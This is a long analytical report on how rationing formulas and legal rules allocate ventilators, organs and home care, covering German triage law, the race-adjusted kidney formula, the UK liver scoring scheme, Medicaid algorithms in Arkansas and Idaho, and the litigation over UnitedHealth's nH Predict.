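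Some of the evidence came from recommendations that many doctors relied on, issued by DIVI, an association for intensive care and emergency medicine. DIVI told doctors to go by a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness and not to give anyone lower priority because of a disability. The court accepted that test. But DIVI also listed frailty, without defining it, as a sign of poor survival chances, and referred to a frailty scale designed for other purposes. Someone who needs help with daily tasks because of a disability could easily score as frail on such a scale. The court did not object to scales as such, since they can speed up urgent decisions and make them more consistent.

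If doctors instead used long-term survival to choose between patients, they would regularly pass over people whose disabilities shorten their lives, and people whose disabilities they wrongly assumed would do so. American advocates had made the same objection to Pennsylvania's points for life expectancy.

The court left the remedy to lawmakers, who could set criteria for triage, require several people to make each decision, require written records, or improve staff training. They also had to protect other patients, avoid overloading hospitals, and leave the final medical judgment to doctors. Dederer (2021), in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage*, argued that a ban on disability discrimination would make sense only as part of a general triage law.

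### What section 5c required

The federal parliament then passed such a law, which came into force on 14 December 2022 as section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. *Germany*, a summary by the Library of Congress' legal staff, gives the main terms. The section applied when intensive care was scarce at least partly because of a communicable disease. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and had to disregard disability, age and frailty. They could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

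Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree on the decision. If they disagreed, a third joined them, according to Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a digest for law students. Other provisions covered documentation, supervision and notification.

Parliament had therefore chosen the prediction target and much of the allocation rule, but left the prediction to doctors. Ben, the invented patient with a heart condition, would have had priority over Ann, because he was more likely to survive the present illness and his shorter life expectancy would not have counted.

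The ban on considering age was harder to reconcile with the survival test. In most of the American studies of COVID-19 patients, age predicted death better than SOFA did. A German doctor who ignored age would have predicted survival less accurately, and some patients might have died as a result. Parliament could still reasonably accept that risk for the sake of equal treatment, so that an 80-year-old would not lose a bed because of how other 80-year-olds fare.

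### The ban on withdrawing treatment

German doctors objected most to the ban on ex-post triage, their term for ending one patient's treatment to give the bed or machine to another. Suppose Jonas has been on a ventilator for two weeks and has a 20% chance of survival. Katrin arrives with a 70% chance, no ventilator is free, and whoever goes without one will die. Section 5c forbade moving the ventilator to Katrin, even though this would raise the expected number of survivors from 0.2 to 0.7.

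Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024) went further and argued that the ban made every other triage rule practically irrelevant. This is true when patients arrive one at a time at a full unit, since there is nothing to decide until a bed becomes free. But if several patients are waiting for that bed, doctors would use the survival test to choose among them, so the claim is exaggerated. Still, a patient who fell ill early in a surge would have had a large advantage over one who fell ill a week later.

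The ban looks better if doctors can't forecast survival as precisely as the example assumes. In the simulation of New York's rule, most patients who lost ventilators at reassessment had a better survival rate than the new patients who got them, and a ban like Germany's would have prevented this. But under the researchers' revised rule, most patients who lost ventilators would have died anyway, so a careful rule for withdrawing treatment might save more lives than a complete ban.

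Patients' sense of security matters as well as their survival. Some ventilator users in New York avoided hospital because they feared that staff would take them off their machines. Under section 5c, a patient whose treatment had begun could be sure that no one would end it to treat someone with a better chance of survival.

### Why the court struck the section down

Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care medicine challenged section 5c, according to the law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). The doctors' union Marburger Bund supported them. The court heard disabled people as experts, which CBP, a Catholic association of disability services, welcomed. The court issued its order on 23 September 2025 and published it on 4 November.

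The doctors argued that the section violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their occupation. The judges rejected the first claim because the doctors had described their work only in general terms, without identifying the specific treatment decisions that would trouble their conscience. The judges accepted that the section interfered with occupational freedom, which includes a doctor's freedom to decide whether and how to treat a patient.

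Such an interference can be lawful, but only if the legislature had the power to pass it. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, leaves to the states any subject it doesn't assign to the federation. The federation may legislate to prevent and combat communicable disease. The court held that this power did not cover triage rules, which determine who gets treatment once hospitals are full and do little to stop an infection from spreading. It also found no need for a uniform national rule; such a need would have given the federation an unwritten power to legislate. Two of the eight justices dissented from the decision to strike the section down.

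Because the section failed at this first step, the court did not decide whether lawmakers may ban the withdrawal of treatment or make short-term survival the only test. A state could pass a law with the same wording, and doctors could challenge that law too. It would interfere with their freedom just as much, so the judges would then have to weigh that freedom against the protection of patients.

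The ruling applies retroactively, so German law treats section 5c as if it had never been in force. The duty from 2021 remains, and according to the Library of Congress, the court indirectly mentioned two ways to meet it. The states could pass their own triage laws, or the federation could regulate the contracts between doctors and patients through its general law on equal treatment. But the federal parliament had explicitly rejected the second approach when it wrote section 5c.

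### Doctors and disability organisations respond

In the Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the medical chamber's president, Christina Hillebrecht, welcomed the ruling but regretted that the court had said nothing about the content of the rules. The chamber's board had opposed the ban on withdrawing treatment since November 2022.

*Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in Hessisches Ärzteblatt, the medical journal of the state of Hesse, went further, arguing that a law can never regulate triage because each decision needs medical and ethical judgment about an individual case. The court had rejected that view in 2021, when it held that lawmakers may set criteria for allocating lifesaving treatment. Section 5c also left the judgment about each patient to doctors. Not all doctors opposed legislation, either. In a press release that the court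 cited in 2021, DIVI had complained that the lack of legal certainty placed an "unbearable" burden on doctors.

The Deutscher Behindertenrat (German Disability Council), an alliance of more than 140 organisations, called the decision a disastrous signal in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025). Its coordinator, Martin Danner, said the ruling left disabled people unprotected for now, and he feared a patchwork of state rules. The federal and state disability commissioners shared this concern. *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), their statement, called for the same standard everywhere, so that a person's survival would not depend on where they live.

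In April 2026, the council published its demands for the new rules in *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. The council wants to keep the ban on withdrawing treatment that still makes medical sense, and to prohibit frailty scales and any judgment about quality of life. It also wants each hospital to have trained representatives who speak for disabled patients during triage, and staff to record the reasons for every decision. In drafting the rules, it wants at least as much say as the medical associations have.

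The council also demands that doctors not compare patients' chances of surviving intensive care when all of them have a real chance. Doctors would then use survival only to decide who is eligible, not who comes first. The council fears that comparisons invite discrimination, but it does not explain how doctors should choose instead. A lottery would be one option, but it would save fewer lives than comparing chances whenever those chances differed widely, as in Persad's calculation.

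### What the states have done

Berlin's government soon accepted that the states were now responsible. In November 2025 it promised to work towards a rule agreed among all the states, according to a reply published by the city's parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025). The following month, in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), Catrin Wahlen, a Green member, asked what the draft would contain and when it would be ready. The government gave no date or agreed contents, answering that the states were still discussing whether and how to act together, and that groups at risk of discrimination should take part.

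The state health ministers met in Hanover on 10 and 11 June 2026 and passed a resolution on triage, proposed by 14 of the 16 states, without a vote against (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). They agreed that Germany needs a law that protects disabled people from discrimination in triage and gives doctors legal certainty. They also decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states can pass such a law themselves or a federal law is needed after all. The lawyers are to set out the minimum that a law must cover and propose wording.

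Four and a half years after the court told lawmakers to act "as soon as possible", the ministers were still asking which legislature should do so. Their caution is understandable, since doctors have already had one statute overturned. If the opinion concludes that a federal law is required, the federation may need either a constitutional amendment or the contract route it rejected in 2022.

### Who should decide

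The council argues that doctors and their associations should not write these rules, because protecting people from discrimination isn't a medical skill. The argument is convincing when applied to choosing what triage should aim for. A doctor may know that Ben probably has four years to live, but her training doesn't equip her to decide whether that should count against him, or whether Jonas should keep his ventilator when Katrin has better odds. Lawmakers can debate such questions in public, and voters can remove lawmakers who choose badly.

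Doctors have a stronger claim than lawmakers to decide how to make the forecast. If parliament had required a particular score, it might have written a poor predictor into law, and the evidence on SOFA shows how easily that could happen. The 2021 ruling allows lawmakers to set the criteria while doctors remain responsible for the medical assessment.

Whether the federation or the states should legislate is mainly a constitutional question, but it has practical consequences. In the United States, the invented pneumonia patient was in the middle band in New York and the top band under the Pittsburgh model. If Germany's 16 states each wrote their own rules, an ambulance could carry a patient across a state border to a hospital with different rules. Identical state laws would avoid this, but every state parliament would have to pass them.

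### What the German and American routes gave disabled people

The American complaints brought faster results. Alabama disavowed its exclusion criteria within 15 days, while the German complainants waited 18 months for a ruling and another year for a statute to take effect. The American agreements could also be more specific. Tennessee and Utah told hospitals to adjust SOFA for patients like Carla, whose inability to speak raises her score. The German court required effective protection but did not specify how to provide it.

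The German complainants won a ruling that the state had violated their rights, while OCR closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania and Utah complaints without finding liability. The German judges required only a real risk of discrimination, not proof that it had happened or was inevitable, whereas the New York ventilator users lost because the court considered their injury not imminent enough.

The German duty also depends less on who is in office, because the constitution binds every German legislature. OCR reached its agreements with individual states and needed officials who wanted to pursue them. But HHS could apply its 2024 rule on disability discrimination to nearly every US hospital by attaching it to federal funding, and the rule's sections on medical treatment stayed in force when states challenged it. Germany's federal parliament, by contrast, tried to regulate triage directly but lacked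 the power to do so.

Lawmakers' duty to protect disabled patients has so far done little for them in practice. Heuking's lawyers advise that doctors may again allocate scarce treatment at their own discretion, within professional standards. In 2021 the court found that those standards and the general laws against discrimination did not protect disabled patients well enough. A patient could ask the court to rule that lawmakers have failed again, but the first complaint took a year and a half, and a hospital in a surge may have to decide within hours whom to treat.

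## Kidneys and livers: allocation formulas challenged in use

Hospitals rarely used ventilator scores, but transplant services use formulas to ration donor organs every day. Patients often wait months or years, so researchers can see how different groups fare, and officials can correct a mistake while many of the people it harmed are still on the list. American officials did this for kidneys by crediting thousands of Black patients with extra waiting time. In the United Kingdom, patients and doctors have challenged the liver formula, which tends to rank younger adults below older ones who are equally ill. That dispute has been much slower to produce a remedy.

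### The race term in the kidney formula

Doctors track kidney disease with the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which estimates how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. A lower number means worse kidney function. American patients can start building waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20 or when they start dialysis, and a longer wait gives them higher priority.

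Laboratories calculate eGFR from a patient's creatinine, age and sex. For years, many also raised the result if the patient was Black. Supporters of this adjustment attributed Black patients' higher average creatinine to greater muscle mass, but they had no evidence for this, according to AFT's *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity*, an overview by clinicians.

For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, a widely used formula from 2009 works like this:

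eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

Suppose Leo is a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.7. His eGFR is 141 × 0.181 × 0.704, or 18.0, without the race term and 20.8 with it. A white man of the same age with the same blood test could start building up waiting time, but Leo could not until his eGFR without the race term fell to 17.3, which would bring his official figure to 20. If he loses 2 points a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 delays his waiting time by about 16 months, unless he starts dialysis sooner.

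Creatinine also caused problems for Black patients in SOFA, but because the score did not adjust for race at all. This made them look sicker than they were, which lowered their priority for a ventilator. In kidney allocation, the adjustment made them look healthier than they were, which lowered their priority for a transplant.

The average difference in creatinine between Black patients and others is real, so a formula without race may make some Black patients look sicker than they are. But the old formula raised every Black patient's estimated kidney function by the same 16%, regardless of build, and the error could set a patient back more than a year in the queue.

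### Giving patients their waiting time back

In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force on the use of race in the formula, and a new formula without race followed in September 2021, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. The new formula puts Leo at 19.1. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national transplant rules, banned race-based formulas for kidney candidates from 27 July 2022. But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the ban did not correct the late start dates the old formula had given Black patients already on the list.

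OPTN's board therefore voted unanimously in December 2022 to restore the lost time (OPTN, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*). The new rule took effect on 5 January 2023, and kidney programmes had a year to review their lists. For each patient, a programme had to document an eGFR that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it (SRTR, the national transplant registry, 2024). Leo's blood test would qualify. OPTN then backdated each qualifying patient's waiting time to the date of that result.

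According to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, a notice from UNOS, which ran the transplant network, every programme had to identify the affected patients and apply for the adjustment on their behalf. Patients therefore did not have to complain or even know about the error. Programmes also had to notify candidates and confirm by 3 January 2024 that they had finished, according to UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities*.

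In the first six months, OPTN counted 6,103 completed waiting-time adjustments, with a median gain of 1.7 years. By July 2023, 491 of the patients who received them had been given a kidney from a deceased donor. Deaths on the waiting list had fallen among Black candidates, but they had also fallen in every other group, so OPTN did not credit the policy with the decline. It planned further reviews after one and two years of measures such as how long Black candidates wait and how many join the list before they need dialysis (OPTN 2024).

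Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues later studied 181,314 kidney candidates for *JAMA Internal Medicine*. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 people had received credit for extra waiting time by June 2025. The median credit was still 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, an increase that epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) describes as short-term. The researchers could not randomise hospitals, so other changes in the same period may explain part of the increase.

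Restoring one patient's place on the waiting list moves others back, because the number of kidneys stays the same. But 69% of the candidates in the study were not Black, so any loss spread among them would be less than half as large per person as the gain for Black candidates. The formula was also the only reason those other candidates had been ahead of patients like Leo.

### Who did not get time back

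*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes what happened to 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. By April 2024, 109 of them had received extra time, an average of 2.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 received none because the hospital lacked their old laboratory results. Of the rest, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

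The missing records are a serious weakness, because patients who saw a kidney doctor late have fewer old blood tests. A patient can sometimes supply the results herself, according to OPTN's *Waiting Time Modifications for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*, but only if someone did the test. OPTN could have given everyone without records a standard credit, such as a year. Some people would then have received more time than they lost, to the disadvantage of others on the list. Under the actual rule, though, many probably lost time and got none back.

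The correction also can't help someone who never joined the queue because her eGFR looked too high for her doctor to refer her.

Only Black candidates could get an adjustment, so the remedy itself uses race. It is probably easier to defend in court than New York's guidance on COVID-19 drugs, which treated race as a risk factor for everyone in a group. OPTN used race to identify candidates whose own results the old formula had changed, and each had to prove this with a blood test.

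### How the UK scores liver patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the United Kingdom, introduced its National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before then, livers went to regional centres, which chose among their own patients mainly by need. The scheme covers livers from donors who die after a brain injury, about half of all donor livers. Most of the others still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

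The service had considered three goals, which British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) explains for patients. It could give each liver to the sickest person, to the person likely to live longest afterwards, or to the person who would gain the most extra life. It chose extra life, and it measures this with the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* defines the score as the difference between two forecasts:

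Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. A computer ranks the compatible patients, and the one with the highest score gets the first offer.

### What a five-year limit does to younger patients

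The period over which a forecast counts survival is its prediction horizon. Suppose Maya is 30 and will live three years without a transplant and 30 years with one. Neil is 62 and will live one year without a transplant and 12 years with one. Their ranking depends on the horizon:

| Years counted | Maya's gain | Neil's gain | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Neil |
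| 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Neil |
| 15 | 15 − 3 = 12 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Maya |
| All | 30 − 3 = 27 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Maya |

A five-year limit excludes 25 of Maya's years after a transplant but only seven of Neil's. Her three years without a transplant still count against her in full.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues also point out, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, that the score is meant to measure benefit but mostly measures how soon someone will die without a liver. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first forecast is roughly 4.5 years for most groups, and the ranking depends almost entirely on the second forecast.

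Researchers tested this with the records of 1,808 patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, combined with simulated data. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 by the usual measures of liver disease, but their scores were much higher. These are the medians, in days:

| Age | Survival with a transplant | Survival without | Transplant Benefit Score |
|---|---|---|---|
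| 25–49 | 1,573 | 861 | 706 |
| 60 or over | 1,599 | 263 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the forecast of survival without a transplant. The American system and the one used in much of continental Europe did not rank these patients by age.

Putting Neil first can still be right. He will die within a year, while Maya has three years in which another liver may arrive, so treating him first could save them both, provided her turn comes. If new patients like Neil keep joining the list, she could stay below them until she is too ill for surgery. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. That was probably an overstatement, since younger adults ranked first for some livers in the service's own simulations, but the risk is real for someone in Maya's position.

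The youngest patients may not always gain the most from a transplant. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates a gain of 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49 and 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69. But that method also includes only survival within a fixed period, so it too may leave out decades of a young person's life.

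The service used a five-year period because it had five years of data, but its statisticians had few observations of patients who waited more than two years. By then, most had received a liver, died or left the list. The patients who left for a transplant had often been the sickest, so dropping them from the data would have made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians instead gave extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, which made the estimates less certain. Forecasting 20 years ahead would involve much more guesswork.

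Instead of lengthening the forecast, the service could have kept it at five years and given younger patients extra priority, or regularly checked how many of them were getting livers. A patient group had warned the service in 2015, three years before the launch, that the five-year limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients".

### Why cancer patients rarely came first

The score also gave low priority to patients with liver cancer, for a different reason. The service used separate models for people with and without cancer, and their predictions were inconsistent. Narayanan and colleagues explain that changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" increased her predicted survival on the waiting list, so she seemed to need a liver less. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) brought the problem to wide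 attention.

The service's monitoring committee had noticed by 2019 that cancer patients were getting few offers. When NHS Blood and Transplant simulated a year of the scheme, cancer patients made up 21% of the list but came first for only 26 of 556 livers, or 5%. In practice they received 12% of the livers, partly because centres can decline an offer for the top-ranked patient.

Patients' forecast survival varied with the year they had joined the waiting list, so the statisticians had to pick one year to represent all new patients. They had used 2009 for cancer. Switching to 2011, with nothing else changed, put cancer patients first for 104 livers instead of 26. Neither year was obviously correct, and a patient reading the list of 28 inputs would not have known that the choice existed.

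The working group recommended new estimates based partly on published survival figures for cancer patients who had been suitable for a transplant but never had one. The service updated the score in October 2022. In the simulation of the recommended version, cancer patients ranked first for 82 livers, or 15%.

The service did not expect the change to save more lives. In its simulations, 48 patients died or were removed from the waiting list for worsening illness, compared with 49 under the old score, and total years of survival fell from 4,086 to 3,886. The group preferred the new version because it considered the old share for cancer patients too small. The change also put younger patients like Maya at a disadvantage, because cancer patients tend to be older. Adults under 50 had received 156 of the 559 livers transplanted that year, but ranked first for only 131 of 556 in the simulation.

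### How doctors and the service defended the score

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, transplant specialists in Leeds and London, defended the scheme in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). One of them had served on the working group. Prasad called transplantation "a zero-sum game", in which helping one patient harms another. A reader's comment under Narayanan's essay summarises their medical argument that younger cancer patients often have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns.

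That may be a good reason to give some cancer patients lower priority. But it concerns survival after a transplant, and the implausible forecast was about survival without one. If doctors want to delay transplants for these patients, they can write that into the rules, where other doctors can dispute it.

The stronger defence is that fewer people died waiting. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the list fell after the scheme began and that survival after transplants did not suffer. Several of these researchers worked for the service or helped design the score. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved lives but suspect that some of the gain came from sharing livers nationally, which began at the same time.

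Later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6% to 12% for the years since. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that time, so the worst years don't prove that the score failed. But the service can't show a steady improvement that would justify the disadvantage to younger patients.

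### Trying to challenge a liver score

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from the *Financial Times*. Her doctors knew little about the calculation and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

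She then found a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a co-author of the cancer critique, had built with his team. Because it gave her access to the working formula, she could change the age, watch the score move and see the pattern without understanding the statistics.

The service opened a formal review of the scheme, and patient charities responded in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). They asked the service to have the calculation independently reviewed, to publish it, and to reconsider the weight it gives to age. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in early adulthood. By September 2025 it had seen a draft of the review. In *NLOS*, it welcomes several of the draft's recommendations: a score based on need, no use of age as an unadjusted factor, a calculator available to patients, and an appeals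 process.

Basing the score on need would make the service's stated goal match what the score already mostly measures. Maya would still get no credit for the decades she stands to gain, but without the age factor she would no longer rank far below Neil if their livers were equally diseased. But older patients may die sooner at the same level of disease, so ignoring age could lead to more deaths on the waiting list.

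The committee finished its work by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who had co-written the cancer critique, would lead the changes, but gave no date for a new score. PSC Support complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

### Why the kidney error was easier to repair

The race term was a biased input that anyone who read the formula could see, and removing it gave each patient a corrected result. OPTN could then use an old blood test to work out when Leo should have joined the queue. Because kidney priority depends partly on waiting time, OPTN could also compensate him by crediting him with the waiting time he had lost.

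The five-year limit is a poorly chosen prediction target, and it was public. But its effect on younger patients depends on how it combines with the other forecasts, so researchers had to run the formula on patient records to measure that effect. Deleting an input would not fully correct it. Someone has to decide whether the service should count five years, fifteen or a whole life, and each choice produces a different ranking. Until that is agreed, nobody can say which liver Maya should have been offered last year, or how much priority she should have now.

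Liver patients also have less time than kidney patients, who can often survive on dialysis while officials correct the list. No machine can replace a failing liver for years. The service can still change who goes first in future. In December 2026, it gave children higher priority for hearts after pressure from families and doctors (The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026)). But for someone as ill as Meredith, an appeal that could correct her own score within days would help more than a better formula in a few years.

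## Home care and nursing care: algorithms that set how much help people get

Ventilators and organs are scarce, but home care and nursing care are limited mainly by what governments and insurers will pay. A formula that gives someone too little help therefore usually saves money rather than another patient's life, so a court can order the care to continue while people argue about the formula. Disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho won such orders. Older patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over a tool that predicts how long they will need nursing home care. In January 2026, the federal government began paying technology companies to review treatment requests with the help of AI.

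### Arkansas: from answers to hours

Arkansas pays attendants to help disabled people on low incomes with tasks such as washing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016 a state nurse assessed each person and used her own judgment to set the weekly hours. The state then switched to Resource Utilization Groups, a system that sorts people by how much care they are likely to use. Nurses still questioned each person, but a computer used some of the answers to assign the person to a group, which determined the hours.

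Suppose Olive can't turn over in bed and needs help with every meal, so the algorithm puts her in a group that gets 38 hours of care a week. If the nurse records that she needs only some help with eating, that answer could move her to the next group down, which gets 25. The nurse can't add hours, even if 25 seems too few.

The claimants said the switch had cut their attendant care by an average of 43%, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). One claimant, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, also went to federal court with Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's. Judge Marshall issued an order in their case in 2016.

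Colin Lecher described some of the system's errors in The Verge in 2018. The software left out problems caused by diabetes and handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. One assessor had also recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing. The amputee could have pointed out that mistake at a hearing, but someone with cerebral palsy could have found every answer on her form correct and still lost hours to a fault in the code. The software's faults came to light through the lawsuit.

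The state courts stopped the algorithm because of how Arkansas had introduced it. A trial judge found that the claimants would probably win and temporarily blocked the new rule, and the state Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017. In May 2018 he struck the rule down because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change, so he didn't have to decide how many hours Ledgerwood needed.

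Arkansas couldn't simply go back to letting nurses set the hours at their discretion. In June 2018 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees both programmes, told the state not to. In an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, an official wrote that CMS would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". CMS had reason to worry, because two nurses can judge the same person differently, as the triage teams in Washington State did. But the software was consistent and still wrong, repeating the same mistake for everyone with cerebral palsy.

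The state's next system was simpler but still used algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, reports that the new system classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although the claimants' representatives had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Winning the first case removed one formula, but the state still needed watching when it adopted another.

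### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho's dispute was about money rather than hours of care. A Medicaid programme there provides community services to adults with developmental disabilities who give up their right to care in an institution. Each person gets an annual budget, and their services can't cost more than that unless they win an appeal.

In July 2011 the state changed the formula that set the budgets, including its variables, weights and constant, according to a summary of the Ninth Circuit (2015) ruling. Many budgets fell, by up to 42% according to the class complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the claimants. Courthouse News reports that one budget fell further, from $54,965 to $24,476, or by about 55%. The claimant known as K.W. was a 30-year-old man with severe epilepsy whose doctors said he needed someone with him around the clock.

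The notices gave only the new amount. Suppose Paul's budget was $50,000: a constant of $15,000, plus $20,000 because he has seizures and $15,000 because he can't dress himself. The state lowers the constant to $10,000 and the weight for seizures to $12,000, so his budget falls to $37,000. Paul's needs haven't changed, but his letter gives only the new figure. He can't tell whether the state changed the formula or someone wrongly recorded that his seizures had stopped, so he doesn't know whether evidence from his doctor would help him challenge the cut.

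When the claimants asked how the state had calculated the cuts, the state refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the claimants won an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the state publish its formulas. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the injunction in 2015.

The state had also tried to improve its notices by listing factors that might have affected a budget. Judge Lynn Winmill found this too vague, because a participant still couldn't tell which of them had changed her budget. His 2014 order extended the protection to everyone in the programme and restored more than $16 million in assistance, as the ACLU announced in *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. This was the third time a federal court had rejected the state's defence of its notices.

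### What was wrong with the data

Richard Eppink, the claimants' lawyer, told the national ACLU in 2017 that the state had built the formula from past records but had thrown out about two-thirds of them because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense. In its own tests, the state had found differences between regions that it couldn't explain. Once the claimants had the formula, their expert found statistical flaws in it.

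Discarding bad records is normal, but it can bias a formula if the people who remain have different needs from those removed. Suppose a state has records for 200 people whose care costs $30,000 a year and 100 people whose care costs $60,000, for an average of $40,000. More complicated care produces more paperwork and more mistakes, so the state discards 120 of the 200 lower-cost records and 80 of the 100 higher-cost ones. The remaining 100 records average $36,000, and a programme that budgeted from that average would be 10% short.

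This example is invented, and Idaho's error may have been larger or smaller. But no individual appeal would reveal a bias like this, because it is in other people's records. Paul would need the whole dataset and a statistician, which he could get only as part of a larger case.

Judge Winmill ruled for the claimants on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes something a person is entitled to (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2016). He held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in the ACLU's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*) and ordered it to add substantial safeguards.

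In October 2016 the judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Replacing the formula took much longer than stopping the cuts. According to the ACLU's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps a judge manage a case, eight years later to speed up the process. The delay made the injunction more important, because it protected people's services while the parties worked on a replacement.

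### Why claimants could do more than triage patients

Medicaid is an entitlement, so a state can't cut someone's benefits without telling her and letting her object. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the government must give people on welfare a hearing before stopping their payments. Under Medicaid's rules, someone who appeals quickly can usually keep her existing services until the hearing.

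Home-care claimants had time to find a lawyer, and unlike families appealing a ventilator decision, they could challenge the formula. Judges could also protect people who had never complained. Triage planners couldn't simply copy this procedure, because other patients would die while a hospital held a ventilator for months during an appeal.

Paul learned from the notice that he had lost $13,000, but without a reason he couldn't tell whether to bring his doctor or a statistician to the hearing. The hearing official could correct his record but had to apply the state's formula, so even if Paul won, the formula would still give seizures the same low weight for the next person. The individual right was still essential to fixing the formula, because the state's failure to give reasons let the claimants challenge the formula in court.

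### nH Predict and UnitedHealth

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people. Many get their benefits through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. UnitedHealth is one of those insurers, and its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how much care patients would need after leaving hospital.

Suppose Rosa, who is 84, goes to a nursing home after breaking her hip. An algorithm predicts a stay of 16 days, the average for similar patients. Her therapist thinks she needs 30. The forecast could be accurate for the group and still be wrong for Rosa, who lives alone and has stairs at home. It may also reflect when insurers stopped paying for earlier patients, rather than when those patients were ready to go home. The prediction does little harm if staff use it to start planning her discharge, but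 a great deal if the insurer uses it to stop paying on day 16.

The two sides dispute whether UnitedHealth did the latter. The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth has said the suit has no merit. It says that the tool helps families and care providers plan, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the insurance plan.

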